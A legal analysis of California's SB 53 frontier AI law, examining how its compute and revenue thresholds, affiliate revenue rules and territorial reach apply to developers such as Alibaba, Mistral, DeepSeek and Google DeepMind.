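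Relying on the annual report could misclassify a company near the threshold. Suppose a growing developer whose financial year also ends in March earned $90 million, $110 million, $130 million and $140 million in the four quarters of 2025, then $180 million in the first quarter of 2026. Its annual report to March 2026 would show revenue of $560 million. But its revenue for calendar 2025 would be $470 million, so it would not be a large frontier developer in 2026.

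Mistral may already have earned more than $500 million in 2026, but that revenue cannot make it a large frontier developer before 1 January 2027. Mistral will not have final accounts for 2026 by then. A company close to the threshold must therefore use preliminary figures to decide whether the heavier duties apply.

The act has no rule for converting currencies, so exchange rates could also decide a close case. Revenue of €430 million is $503 million at $1.17 to the euro and $499 million at $1.16. Companies normally convert a year's revenue at average rates for their accounts, and a court would probably accept that method. Using the rate on 31 December would be simpler, but a change in the exchange rate in the last week of the year could then change a company's legal status.

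A developer can meet the compute test on any day of the year. Suppose Mistral earns $900 million in 2026 and on 1 March 2027 begins a training run in which it intends to use 1.5 × 10^26 operations. It becomes a large frontier developer that day and must have a frontier AI framework. If it had begun the same run on 1 December 2026, it would have been a frontier developer with lighter duties for one month, then a large frontier developer from 1 January 2027.

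If Alibaba began a training run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations but stopped at 5 × 10^25 for lack of chips, it would still have "initiated the training of" a frontier model. A company could also cross the 10^26 threshold without planning to at the outset. If it used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and later added 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26. It would become a frontier developer when it began the additional training if it intended to reach that total, and otherwise when the count passed 10^26.

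So it matters whether a new model continues the training of an old one. Small updates to one model could together cross the threshold. Qwen4-Max was probably trained from scratch, because Alibaba redesigned its attention mechanism, the connections between its layers and the way it represents tokens, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary of the launch on a Korean developers' forum. If Alibaba had kept the old design and continued training the same parameters, the compute for Qwen3.8-Max would have counted too.

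### The Department of Technology's review

Whether these rules change depends partly on the California Department of Technology, whose first recommendations to the Legislature are due by 1 January 2027. Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025) explains that the department's yearly review covers the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer.

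The act directs the department to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, if possible before training, and that outsiders can verify. These aims can conflict. A developer can easily apply the present compute test before training because it knows how large a run it has planned, but outsiders cannot see the plan and often cannot see how much compute was actually used.

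Anyone can check Alibaba's revenue in its quarterly results, but nobody outside the company can calculate the compute used to train its latest models without guessing at the training data. Mistral's revenue is uncertain because the public figures are an annualized estimate and a target. For both companies, training compute is more likely than revenue to decide whether the act applies after 1 January.

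Alibaba's latest release, Qwen4-Max, made the company's training compute harder to estimate. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, so outsiders could confirm the number of parameters. It offers Qwen4-Max only through its own services, so outsiders have to rely on the company's description. They can't tell from either release how much data or reinforcement learning Alibaba used.

SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the state how much compute it has used. A company that concludes it is below 10^26 operations can publish nothing, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is exempt or violating the act. The state could require companies above the revenue threshold to report the compute of their largest training run, even if it was below 10^26. This would make coverage easier to check, but it would also impose a duty on companies that the act does not currently cover.

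On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long study of the act's implementation. The study includes "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It describes the act as trusting developers to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. That approach depends on knowing which companies are covered, because the state cannot check a framework that a company never publishes.

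The department could also recommend raising or lowering the compute threshold, which could strongly affect whether foreign developers are covered. The act directs it to keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier of AI development, which is an argument for raising the threshold as training runs grow. Baker Botts cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the threshold rose to 10^27, Alibaba and Mistral would probably stay below it for longer.

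The case for lowering the compute threshold is that compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Singer and Phillips-Robins warned that efficiency gains could produce more capable and riskier models below 10^26 operations. Epoch estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading American model when it came out in August 2025, took only 6.6 × 10^25 operations, though it grades this estimate "speculative". Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came first in four of the 16 benchmark results that Alibaba published for it, ahead of rivals from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot. Companies choose which results to publish, but a model that competes at this level is close to the frontier even if its training used a fifth of the threshold compute.

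The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. If California adopted that threshold, Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released in 2025, would exceed it by Epoch's estimate, and Alibaba would meet both of SB 53's tests. Moonshot would probably meet the compute test with Kimi K3. Mistral would meet it by training a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, less than half the number Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max.

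## DeepSeek, High-Flyer and Google DeepMind: whose revenue is added together

Whether Alibaba and Mistral meet SB 53's revenue threshold depends on their own sales. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 and V4 models, had revenue of only about $7 million in 2025, far below the threshold. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls High-Flyer, a hedge fund manager that may have earned 100 times as much that year. If the two companies are affiliates, the act adds their revenues together, and DeepSeek could face the act's heaviest duties despite having almost no sales of its own.

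### How the affiliate rule works

A developer's affiliates can be above, below or beside it in a chain of control, so adding up their revenue takes four steps:

1. Identify the person that trained the frontier model or began its training.
2. Look upward for anyone who controls that person, then for anyone who controls the controller, until the chain ends.
3. Look downward from everyone in the chain to find the developer's subsidiaries and sister companies.
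4. Add the gross revenues of all of them for the previous calendar year.

Suppose a developer earned $60 million last year and its sister company, a hotel chain, earned $480 million. Their parent has no revenue of its own. The combined revenue is $540 million, so the developer meets the revenue test, although neither company would meet it alone. The CCPA is narrower, because it extends to a company's parent or subsidiary only if the two share a brand and consumers' personal information.

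An investor's revenue counts in full if the investor controls the developer, and otherwise not at all. Suppose an investor with $5 billion in revenue owns 30 percent of a developer that has no sister company. If the investor controls the developer, the whole $5 billion counts, rather than 30 percent of it.

The act does not specify how to treat sales between companies in the same group. If $50 million of the developer's $60 million in revenue came from the hotel chain, the group took in only $490 million from outsiders. Consolidated accounts would leave out the internal $50 million, and the word "collectively" in the revenue test gives some support for doing the same.

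The act also does not say on what date a company must be an affiliate for its revenue to count. Suppose a conglomerate with $10 billion in 2026 revenue buys a small frontier developer on 1 March 2027. The developer may become a large frontier developer that day, because its new affiliates had enough revenue in the preceding year. Or it may not become one until 1 January 2028, because the companies were not a group in 2026. The wording, "together with its affiliates collectively had", fits either reading. The first reading reflects the developer's present resources more closely, and the Legislature cared about resources.

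### What counts as control

SB 53 does not define control, and law firm summaries such as Wilson Sonsini's (2025) repeat the affiliate rule without explaining the word. A court would probably start with securities law, because the act defines an affiliate almost exactly as Rule 405, a federal rule on registering securities, does. Rule 405 defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise." The California Corporations Code defines affiliate and control similarly, but for some purposes, such as approving mergers, control requires more than 50 percent of the votes.

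Under the CCPA, a person controls a business if they hold more than half of any class of its voting shares, control the election of most of its directors, or have a controlling influence over its management. The federal Investment Company Act of 1940 presumes that someone with more than 25 percent of a company's votes controls it and that someone with less does not, although evidence can overturn either presumption.

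All of these tests normally treat a majority shareholder as a controller, but they can give different results for a large minority shareholder. A 40 percent holder fails a strict majority test but may still have the power to direct the company if thousands of small investors own the rest and seldom vote.

The power to direct management is probably the right test for SB 53, because the drafters used wording that securities lawyers have long read to mean that power. A majority-ownership test would also be easy to avoid, since a parent could keep 49 percent of a developer and a contractual right to choose its board.

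### Who controls DeepSeek and High-Flyer

The choice of test makes no difference for DeepSeek. Liang held a majority of both DeepSeek and High-Flyer in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang's funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026). By April he owned 84.3 percent of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly, according to Caproasia's *China AI Startup DeepSeek Billionaire Founder Liang Wenfeng (Age 41) Fortune Increased* (2026).

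DeepSeek then sold shares to outside investors for the first time. It raised about 50 billion yuan in June at a valuation of about 400 billion. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang supplied around 20 billion of the money raised himself, which secured his control of the company. After a second round in the autumn, the new investors' joint vehicle held 17.3 percent, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). If both rounds diluted the existing owners equally, Liang still has roughly 65 percent.

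No other investor has a comparable stake. The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest outside contributors to the second round, each providing about 9.6 percent of the money. Each got less than 2 percent of DeepSeek in return, in addition to a small stake from the first round.

DeepSeek and High-Flyer are therefore sister companies, both controlled by Liang. It should not matter that Liang is an individual. SB 53 does not define "person", but it uses "natural person" where it means a human being, which implies that "person" alone covers both humans and companies.

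The two companies also have close practical ties. Liang has said that High-Flyer's research budget paid for DeepSeek's research. *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026) reports that High-Flyer also stockpiled Nvidia chips for a computing cluster that DeepSeek later used. The affiliate rule does not require such ties, but they illustrate why a legislature interested in resources would count a sister company's revenue, since DeepSeek's own sales would never have paid for those chips.

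### Fees, trading gains and clients' gains

DeepSeek earned about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, according to The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* (2026). For DeepSeek to meet the revenue test in 2026, High-Flyer and any other affiliates would need to have earned about $493 million together in 2025.

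High-Flyer publishes no accounts, but Li Minghong, an investment director at another Chinese fund company, told Bloomberg that High-Flyer could have had more than $700 million in revenue that year. It managed over 70 billion yuan, and its funds returned 56.6 percent on average. Li assumed it charged 1 percent of assets a year and 20 percent of gains.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If the funds held 70 billion yuan at the end of 2025 and no money entered or left during the year, they started the year with about 44.7 billion and gained 25.3 billion. A fifth of that gain is 5.1 billion yuan, or about $700 million at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. The table uses the same assumptions.

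| Money | Rough amount in 2025 | Does it count as High-Flyer's gross revenue? |
|---|---|---|
| Management fees | $60 million to $100 million | Yes |
| Performance fees | $700 million | Yes |
| Gains on High-Flyer's own money | Not public | Probably |
| Gains that belong to clients | Up to $2.8 billion after performance fees | Probably not |

Fees count as revenue under any definition because they are payment for a service. Gains on a firm's own investments probably count too, since American financial companies such as Goldman Sachs and Blackstone report them as part of revenue. The tax code's definition of gross receipts, which the SB 253 rule borrows, fits trading poorly because it starts from the full sale price. A trader who buys shares for $100 and sells them for $101 would have receipts of $101 and a gain of $1. The code excludes some financial transactions, and a court would have good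 reason to count only the gain.

Gains in High-Flyer's funds belong to its clients, though they could arguably still be included. Each fund may be a separate legal person, and High-Flyer decides everything it buys and sells. High-Flyer might therefore control the funds under the wording of Rule 405, which would make them affiliates with revenue of their own. But High-Flyer cannot spend its clients' savings on DeepSeek, so including the gains would do little to measure the developer's resources.

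Who owns an investment can therefore matter more than its size. When the memory chip maker CXMT listed its shares in 2026, two High-Flyer management firms received 20.2 million of them, the largest allocation to any Chinese private fund manager, according to Hedgeweek's *DeepSeek founder's hedge funds secure biggest private allocation in CXMT IPO*. If those shares went into clients' funds, High-Flyer's revenue includes only its fee on any gain, but if High-Flyer bought some for itself, its whole gain on them probably counts as revenue.

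High-Flyer stopped taking outside money for its funds a few years ago, according to Bloomberg. Some of the 70 billion yuan may belong to Liang, the firm or its staff, who might pay no fees. If only half the assets paid fees, the fees would total about $400 million, which alone would not put DeepSeek over the threshold. But the other half would have gained about $1.75 billion, so the two companies would still be well over the threshold if the owners' gains counted as revenue.

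### DeepSeek's status in 2026 and 2027

DeepSeek probably meets the revenue test for 2026, but it is a large frontier developer only if it also meets the compute test. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.1 was far below the threshold of 10^26 operations, but DeepSeek has released newer models and raised about 155 billion yuan. *DeepSeek被曝冲刺5000亿元估值！年化营收达67亿* (江, 2026) reports that the company uses more than 70 percent of its computing power for training. DeepSeek could afford a training run above the threshold, but that is not evidence that it has begun one.

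DeepSeek's status in 2026 also depends on whether "annual gross revenues" means worldwide revenue. High-Flyer is a Chinese manager of Chinese funds and presumably earns little or nothing in California. If only Californian revenue counted, adding High-Flyer's revenue to DeepSeek's would make almost no difference.

The September 2025 amendments raised the revenue threshold fivefold, yet they brought DeepSeek closer to the heavier duties, because they also added affiliates' revenue.

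Whether DeepSeek is a large frontier developer in 2027 will depend less on High-Flyer's revenue. DeepSeek's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion by September 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. That is about $83 million a month. If DeepSeek earned this much in each of the last five months of 2026, its revenue for the year would be about $487 million, just short of the $500 million threshold. High-Flyer's 1 percent management fee on 70 billion yuan would add about $100 million, so the two companies together would exceed the threshold even if High-Flyer's funds made no gains in 2026.

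### Alibaba's stake in Moonshot

Alibaba is a shareholder of Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, according to 网易科技's *一把爆赚千亿，阿里投遍AI，能否再造阿里系* (2026). Alibaba reported in 2024 that it had acquired about 36 percent of Moonshot. That percentage has probably fallen, because Moonshot has since raised more money. Jiang put Moonshot's valuation at $30 billion in June 2026.

Alibaba's 36 percent stake in Moonshot fails a majority test. If the stake carried the same share of the votes, the Investment Company Act would presume control, but if new investors had diluted Alibaba to 24 percent, the Act would presume no control. Under Rule 405, a court would look at who appoints Moonshot's directors and what Alibaba's contracts with Moonshot allow Alibaba to decide. A right to veto a sale of Moonshot would protect Alibaba's investment without letting it run the business.

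The available evidence suggests that Alibaba does not control Moonshot. The two companies sell competing models. Chen (2026) reported in *From CXMT to Zhipu AI, Alibaba's strategic investments are paying off* that Alibaba has also invested in Zhipu, another competitor. If minority stakes like these amounted to control, Moonshot and Zhipu would be affiliates of each other, even though they compete for the same customers.

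Alibaba's revenue counts toward Moonshot's only if Alibaba controls Moonshot, in which case Moonshot would pass the revenue test at once. It would then become a large frontier developer on the day it began a training run of more than 10^26 operations. Its training would not make Alibaba a frontier developer, because the act combines affiliates' revenue but not their compute.

### Google DeepMind and the company that "trained" the model

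Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google bought the original DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, a Californian research group, in 2023. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is based in Mountain View, California. A foreign laboratory can therefore meet the revenue test because of an American parent, just as DeepSeek may meet it because of a Chinese sister company.

Alphabet had revenue of $350 billion in 2024 and more in 2025. About half comes from the United States. If California's share of U.S. revenue matched its share of the U.S. population, Alphabet earned around $20 billion there in 2024. Google DeepMind would pass the revenue test even if only Californian revenue counted.

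The person that trained a Gemini model is harder to identify. "Google DeepMind" is the name of a research organisation whose staff may work for different legal entities in Britain and the United States. Under SB 53, the developer is the person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" the model, and the definition refers to the computing power that this person "has used, or intends to use". The best candidates are the companies whose employees ran the training and controlled the chips while it ran. A parent company that ordered the run could also qualify, because it arguably initiated the training. A parent that only approved the budget is a weaker candidate.

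More than one company can fit the definition, and each would owe the duties. The act requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework "on its internet website", but it does not forbid companies in a group from sharing a document or a website, and a second identical copy would not benefit the public. Google DeepMind first published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in 2024, before SB 53 existed. A single framework like this should be enough for the group if it makes clear which companies it binds.

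The state still has to show which company adopted the framework, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty when a developer breaks "its own frontier AI framework". That company may be easier to sue if it is in California, but a court with jurisdiction over a parent or its subsidiary does not automatically have jurisdiction over the other.

Affiliates that had no part in the training have no obligations under SB 53. YouTube's advertising revenue helps make Google DeepMind a large frontier developer, but that doesn't mean YouTube needs a framework. The same is true of High-Flyer if DeepSeek's operating company, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research, trained the models. If High-Flyer's employees carried out a training run above the threshold, High-Flyer would be a frontier developer itself.

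A group might try to exploit this by dividing one training run between two subsidiaries. Suppose the first uses 8 × 10^25 operations to pretrain a model, and the second uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but neither subsidiary has used that much by itself, and the definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that "the person has used". A court could find that the parent initiated the whole project and intended to use the full amount. The act would be clearer if it combined affiliates' compute as well as their revenue.

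### When the owner is a government

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi develops the Falcon models and belongs to a government research council. Its best-known large model, Falcon 180B from 2023, used far less compute than SB 53's threshold. If the institute trained a frontier model, its status as a large frontier developer could depend on whether the emirate's other income counted toward its revenue.

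SB 53 does not define "person," although the vetoed SB 1047 limited the word to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups, and New York's law also defines it. Courts interpreting other statutes have differed on whether the word covers government bodies. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" whom a plaintiff could sue under the state's False Claims Act. In *Pfizer v. Government of India* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a foreign government was a "person" that could sue under American antitrust law. Both courts relied heavily on the purpose of the statute they were interpreting.

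Taxes are not normally called "gross revenues", so a court would probably leave them out even if it treated Abu Dhabi as a person. State-owned companies are a bigger problem. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, is plainly a person and has revenue of tens of billions of dollars a year. To be an affiliate, ADNOC must be "under common control with" the institute, but the definition does not require the common controller to be a person too. On a literal reading of the definition, ADNOC's revenue could count even if the government's own revenue did not.

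European merger law adds together the revenue of state-owned companies only if they cannot make commercial decisions independently of each other. In 2016, the European Commission reviewed a nuclear power venture between France's EDF and China General Nuclear. It added the revenue of other Chinese state-owned energy companies to China General Nuclear's because it found that the central government could influence their commercial decisions. A California court could use the same test and leave out ADNOC's revenue if the oil company and the institute ran their affairs separately.

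State investors also have a small stake in DeepSeek. They supplied 27 percent of the money in the second round, according to Griessel, which corresponds to less than 5 percent of the company. That is not control under any of the tests above. California could argue that the Chinese government can direct any company in China, whatever its shareholding, but a court is more likely to require control through shares, board appointments or a contract. If a government's general power over companies in its territory counted as control, every Chinese company would be an affiliate of every other, and the revenue threshold would exclude none of them.

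## Does the law follow a company that trains and sells abroad? Sullivan v. Oracle and the presumption against extraterritoriality

A developer can meet SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds without doing anything in California, and the act does not specify whether such a developer must comply with the duties it imposes on large frontier developers.

A court could fill this gap in three ways. It could hold that SB 53 binds every qualifying developer in the world (the no-link reading). It could require the developer to have some link to California and then apply the act to all of its frontier models (the developer-link reading). Or it could apply the act only to models that people can obtain or use in California (the model-link reading).

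### The case for each reading

The no-link reading follows the text most closely, since neither definition of a covered developer mentions a place. Even the 24-hour rule for emergencies could work anywhere, because the authorities a developer may notify include any law enforcement or public safety agency "with jurisdiction." If the danger were in Lyon, that would include the Lyon police.

The practical argument for this reading is that a developer could otherwise avoid the act by blocking Californian customers, even though someone who stole its model could still use it against Californians. But it would also require a company that had never dealt with anyone in California to send regular risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

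The closest thing to an endorsement is *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, by Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank. It says that SB 53 lacks New York's territorial limit and "was explicitly framed to go beyond state borders". A LexBlog commentary predicts that the two thresholds will limit the act to "global-scale tech corporations", which makes size the main limit, but it does not argue that the act covers a company with no tie to California.

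The developer-link reading has less support in the wording, because a court would have to read the link into the statute. Its main support is how California courts usually treat a statute that doesn't say where it applies. It also suits the framework, which describes how a whole company manages risk. If the company has a real connection with California, the state has a reason to want the whole framework.

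Law firms tend to assume this reading without arguing for it, as Morrison Foerster did in its advice on the act. In an article on the legal commentary site JD Supra, Baker Botts noted that the act is not expressly limited to developers based in California and said it expected the state to apply it to companies that sell AI products there.

The transparency report requirement gives the model-link reading some textual support, because a developer must publish a report for each model it deploys. The reading also has practical appeal, since California has the clearest interest in models its residents can use, and a foreign company would not have to answer to California for a product it sells only in Japan. No one prominent has argued for reading SB 53 this way, although New York's legislature wrote something similar into its own law.

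### How the California Supreme Court treats silence about place

Under the presumption against extraterritoriality, courts assume that a state statute does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature indicates otherwise. They also presume that a statute governs conduct anywhere inside the state. Being foreign is therefore not in itself a defence for a company that breaks a California statute in California.

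The usual test for whether a California statute applies outside the state comes from *North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury* (1916). The salmon-packing company, based in San Francisco, hired Oscar Anderson there for the 1914 season, and he was injured while working in Alaska. California's Industrial Accident Commission awarded compensation under a statute that did not specify where an injury had to occur. The California Supreme Court first upheld the award, then reheard the case and annulled it. Justice Sloss wrote that a statute operates outside the state only if the legislature clearly expressed that intention, or if a court can reasonably infer it from the act's wording, aims, subject or history.

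This decision is the hardest precedent to reconcile with the no-link reading. Sloss described workers' compensation as an obligation that the law attaches to the "status" of employer. SB 53 similarly attaches the framework duty to the status of large frontier developer. Although the salmon company was based in California and had hired Anderson there, the compensation statute's general wording did not cover an injury in Alaska.

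SB 53 also differs from the compensation statute. The compensation statute replaced every other liability for the injury, so applying it in Alaska would have displaced Alaskan law. SB 53's duties are cumulative, so they add to duties under other laws without replacing any. The Legislature had also expressly limited some neighbouring provisions of the 1914 statute to California, including those on workplace safety. SB 53 has no such provisions from which a court could infer that the rest of the law is limited too.

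The Legislature can overcome the presumption by stating explicitly that a law applies outside California. In 1915 it gave the commission power over injuries outside the state if the worker lived in California and had made the employment contract there. In a later case, whose text is on FindLaw, a worker named Palma signed a contract in San Francisco in 1932 for a salmon season in Alaska and was injured in Alaska. Justice Stone, writing for the US Supreme Court, upheld a California award for the injury.

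*Diamond Multimedia* concerned alleged wrongdoing in California that harmed people elsewhere. Investors claimed that the company, based in San Jose, had inflated its share price with false statements. A California statute prohibited market manipulation "in this state", and the company argued that only people who had bought or sold shares in California could sue under it.

The court disagreed, five to two. In *Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc. v. Superior Court (Pass)*, Justice Baxter (1999) held that "in this state" described where the manipulation had to happen, so investors anywhere could sue over manipulation in California. Baxter explained that the presumption is against extending a statute's "prohibitions and remedies" to conduct in a foreign jurisdiction.

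That definition suggests that the presumption does not affect SB 53's thresholds. The act uses compute and revenue to classify developers, but it neither requires nor forbids training a model or earning money. A court can count a training run in Hangzhou towards the threshold of 10^26 operations without regulating that run. The presumption does matter for the duties the act imposes on a covered developer.

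In *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp* (2011), the California Supreme Court considered claims by three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona and trained customers for Oracle, a software company headquartered in California. Between 2001 and 2004, the three worked 74, 110 and 20 days in California. They claimed overtime for full days and weeks worked in the state. For weeks worked elsewhere, they relied on California's unfair competition law, which lets people sue over business practices that break other laws.

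The instructors won on their work in California because the overtime statute covered "any work" beyond eight hours in a day and the Legislature had made no exception for people who lived elsewhere. They lost on their work in other states, although Oracle had decided at its California headquarters to treat them as exempt from overtime. The court held that failing to pay overtime was unlawful, but adopting a mistaken policy was not unlawful in itself. The agreed facts did not show where Oracle had paid the wages, and the court accepted that the law "might conceivably apply" if Oracle had paid them in California.

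*Ward* is the most useful case for SB 53. United Airlines, based in Illinois, employed pilots and flight attendants who lived in California but did most of their work outside the state's airspace. They wanted wage statements with the details that California's Labor Code requires. The relevant section did not specify its geographic scope.

In *Ward v. United Airlines, Inc.* (2020), Justice Kruger wrote for a unanimous court that the presumption could not decide the case, because the employment had elements both inside and outside California. The better question was "what kinds of California connections will suffice", and the answer could differ between statutes. For wage statements, the court looked at where employees worked. The wage-statement section covers people who work mostly in California, and transport workers who do not work mostly in any one state but do some work in California and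 have their work base there. Whether employees lived, received pay or paid tax in California did not matter.

*Ward* also weakens the argument that SB 53 must apply worldwide because the Legislature left out a territorial limit. United asked the court to read into the wage-statement section an exemption that a related regulation contained for airline staff under certain union agreements. The court refused because the Legislature had not enacted one, yet in the same opinion it supplied a geographic limit that the Legislature had not enacted either. Courts usually conclude that an exemption missing from a statute does not exist, but when a statute doesn't mention territory, they may still have to work out what connection to California it requires.

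*Has California Lost Its Jurisdictional Anchor For Securities Fraud Actions?* (2014) takes a similar view of another statute that is silent on its territorial reach. It discusses a 2013 amendment that removed "in this state" from a section on securities offers and sales, and expresses doubt that the Legislature meant to cover transactions occurring entirely elsewhere. This is only one lawyer's opinion. The evidence can also support the opposite conclusion, because the Legislature kept "in this state" in two neighbouring sections and so may have removed it deliberately from this one.

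### Where each duty takes place

Under *Ward*, a court would probably consider what each duty in SB 53 regulates before giving one answer for the whole statute. The duty to publish a framework is difficult because a failure to publish has no obvious location. It might occur where the developer's managers work, where its servers are, or where people would have read the framework.

*Sullivan* suggests that the managers' location should not decide the matter, since the violation is the failure to publish rather than the decision behind it. *Ward* suggests that asking where the failure occurred may be pointless. The *Ward* court imagined a wage statement that a payroll department prepares in one state, an employee receives in another, and headquarters approves in a third. It called a test based on where the conduct occurs "hopelessly indeterminate" for the duty to provide such a statement.

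California could argue that the failure occurs in the state because Californians cannot read the missing framework, but the same is true of people everywhere else. In *Ward*, receiving a wage statement in California did not count, because it followed from where the employee lived. Similarly, a web page would be readable in California because of how the internet works, so its readability there is not evidence of a connection between the company and the state.

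A court would then have to consider the framework's purpose. In *Ward*, the court reasoned that wage statements help ensure correct pay for work, so the place of work should matter. A framework informs officials and the public about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The relevant links would therefore be the ways the developer or its models could create that risk in California, such as doing training work or storing model weights in the state, or giving people there access to the models.

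Any frontier model could harm Californians, wherever the developer keeps it. That risk is the best practical argument for the no-link reading, but it does little to link a particular developer to California, because every frontier model in the world poses it.

If the act binds a developer, the developer's framework must cover "the large frontier developer's frontier models". The act makes no exception for a model the company never offers in California. Because the framework must address unreleased weights and internal use, it covers even models that no customer can obtain. It would be strange to include a model that a company uses only in its Paris office but exclude one it sells only in France.

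Under the model-link reading, SB 53 would cover either model only if someone in California used it. A developer could then sell an older model to Californians, keep its most capable one in Paris, and publish a framework that omitted the Paris model. The text does not support that result, which would leave out the model that may matter most for catastrophic risk.

The duty to comply with the framework is more plainly extraterritorial. Suppose a Chinese developer sells one model in California, and its framework promises to test, before release, whether each of its models can help someone make biological weapons. If it skips the test for a model it sells only in China, the violation concerns work done in China on a product for the Chinese market.

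A court might require this developer to publish a framework for all its models but refuse to penalise the skipped test. That would fit Baxter's description of the presumption, but it would separate duties that the Legislature put in one sentence. It would also make the framework less useful, because Californians could not rely on the company to follow it outside the state.

The duty to publish a transparency report depends on the word "deploy", which covers release to a third party anywhere. The definition distinguishes release from internal use, and the third party's location doesn't affect that distinction. The drafters may also have been thinking of online releases that reach many countries at once. Neither explanation suggests that they considered a release confined to another country, so the lack of any reference to California is weak evidence that they meant to cover one.

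The choice of reading can change when the report is due. Suppose a developer that already sells one model in California releases another in Japan in March and in California in June. The report is due by the March release under the no-link and developer-link readings, but not until June under the model-link reading. However, the duty applies when a developer deploys "a new frontier model" or a substantially modified one, and the developer could argue in June that an unchanged model from March is no longer new. To require a report then, a court would have to read the phrase as "new to California."

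Developers send incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks to the Office of Emergency Services, which is in California. The state could compare these reports to the wages in *Sullivan*, where the place of payment might have mattered, and argue that a failure to report occurs in California because the report was due there. This argument is stronger than the one about websites, but it would make the presumption easy to overcome, because the Legislature could regulate conduct anywhere in the world by requiring someone to send a form to a state office.

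The place of the incident may be a better guide. If a developer loses control of a model and someone dies in Fresno, California has a direct interest in a report, even if the developer has no other connection with the state. If the death occurs in Osaka, California's interest depends on the developer's other links to the state. The act's definition of a critical safety incident does not distinguish between the two cases.

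A developer can make a false statement about catastrophic risk in one country and mislead people in another. *Diamond Multimedia* involved statements from California that affected buyers elsewhere. A Paris developer that deceived Californians would be in the reverse situation. California would have a stronger case for applying its law to a safety page written for customers in the state than to an interview in a French newspaper, even if both made the same false statement.

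The employment cases apply more directly to the whistleblower rules. A safety researcher who works in Palo Alto should be protected regardless of where the employer is incorporated or sells its models, because the rules govern how someone working in California is treated. A colleague who works entirely in Paris probably would not be. Someone who visits Palo Alto from Paris for a month is harder to classify. *Sullivan* applied California's overtime law to visitors who worked full days and weeks in the state, but the California Supreme Court declined to assume that the state's other wage rules would also apply to them.

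### Did the Legislature want a wider reach?

Under the *North Alaska Salmon* test, a court can infer a wider reach from an act's purpose, subject matter or history, so the definitions are not the only relevant evidence. SB 53's liberal-construction clause supports a broad reading, but *Ward* shows the likely limits of such a rule.

California courts construe wage laws liberally too. In *Ward*, that was one reason the court rejected United's proposal to protect only people who worked mostly in California. The proposal could have left many transport workers without any state's protection. Liberal construction made a modest link to California sufficient, but Kruger still required workers to be based in the state and do some work there.

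The legislative findings are mixed. They mention "Californians and the California economy" when describing the benefits of AI, but refer more broadly to "the public", "policymakers" and "public authorities" when describing its dangers. The broader terms could suggest that the Legislature was concerned about people everywhere, though in a California statute they would normally mean California's public and officials. The first finding also praises the companies and universities that make the state a leader in AI, which suggests that the Legislature had local developers in mind.

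The act's subject matter is better evidence for the no-link reading, because a model developed in any country could cause the kind of disaster in California that the act addresses. But many dangers that states regulate can cross borders. If that alone overcame the presumption, the presumption would have little effect in the fields where conflicts with foreign governments are most likely.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Newsom's signing message presented the act as a blueprint for other states and argued for California's role in shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". A blueprint influences other governments when they copy it, so the message does not imply that California's own statute binds companies in their territory.

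This also weakens Gluck's remark that the law was framed to go beyond state borders. In a more detailed entry in the same chart, Gluck notes that the act is not limited to developers based in California and that Newsom's message framed it as a blueprint beyond the state. The first point is correct but doesn't settle what link to California the act requires. The second concerns the law's influence rather than its legal scope. Newsom also wrote the message after the Legislature had voted, so it is poor evidence of what legislators intended.

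Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised each duty in the September 2025 bill and listed no territorial condition. They would probably have written the same summary whether they favoured a worldwide reach or had never considered the question. They also called the bill "very light-touch", which slightly supports the reading that the act requires no link to California, since a duty to publish is less intrusive abroad than a duty to change a product. But the act also requires companies to follow what they publish.

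*Sullivan* gives courts another reason to require a link to California. The court wrote that it would not read a statute in a way that raised serious constitutional questions if the language reasonably allowed another reading. Applying SB 53 to a company with no such link would raise those questions, while applying it to one that sells in California would raise fewer.

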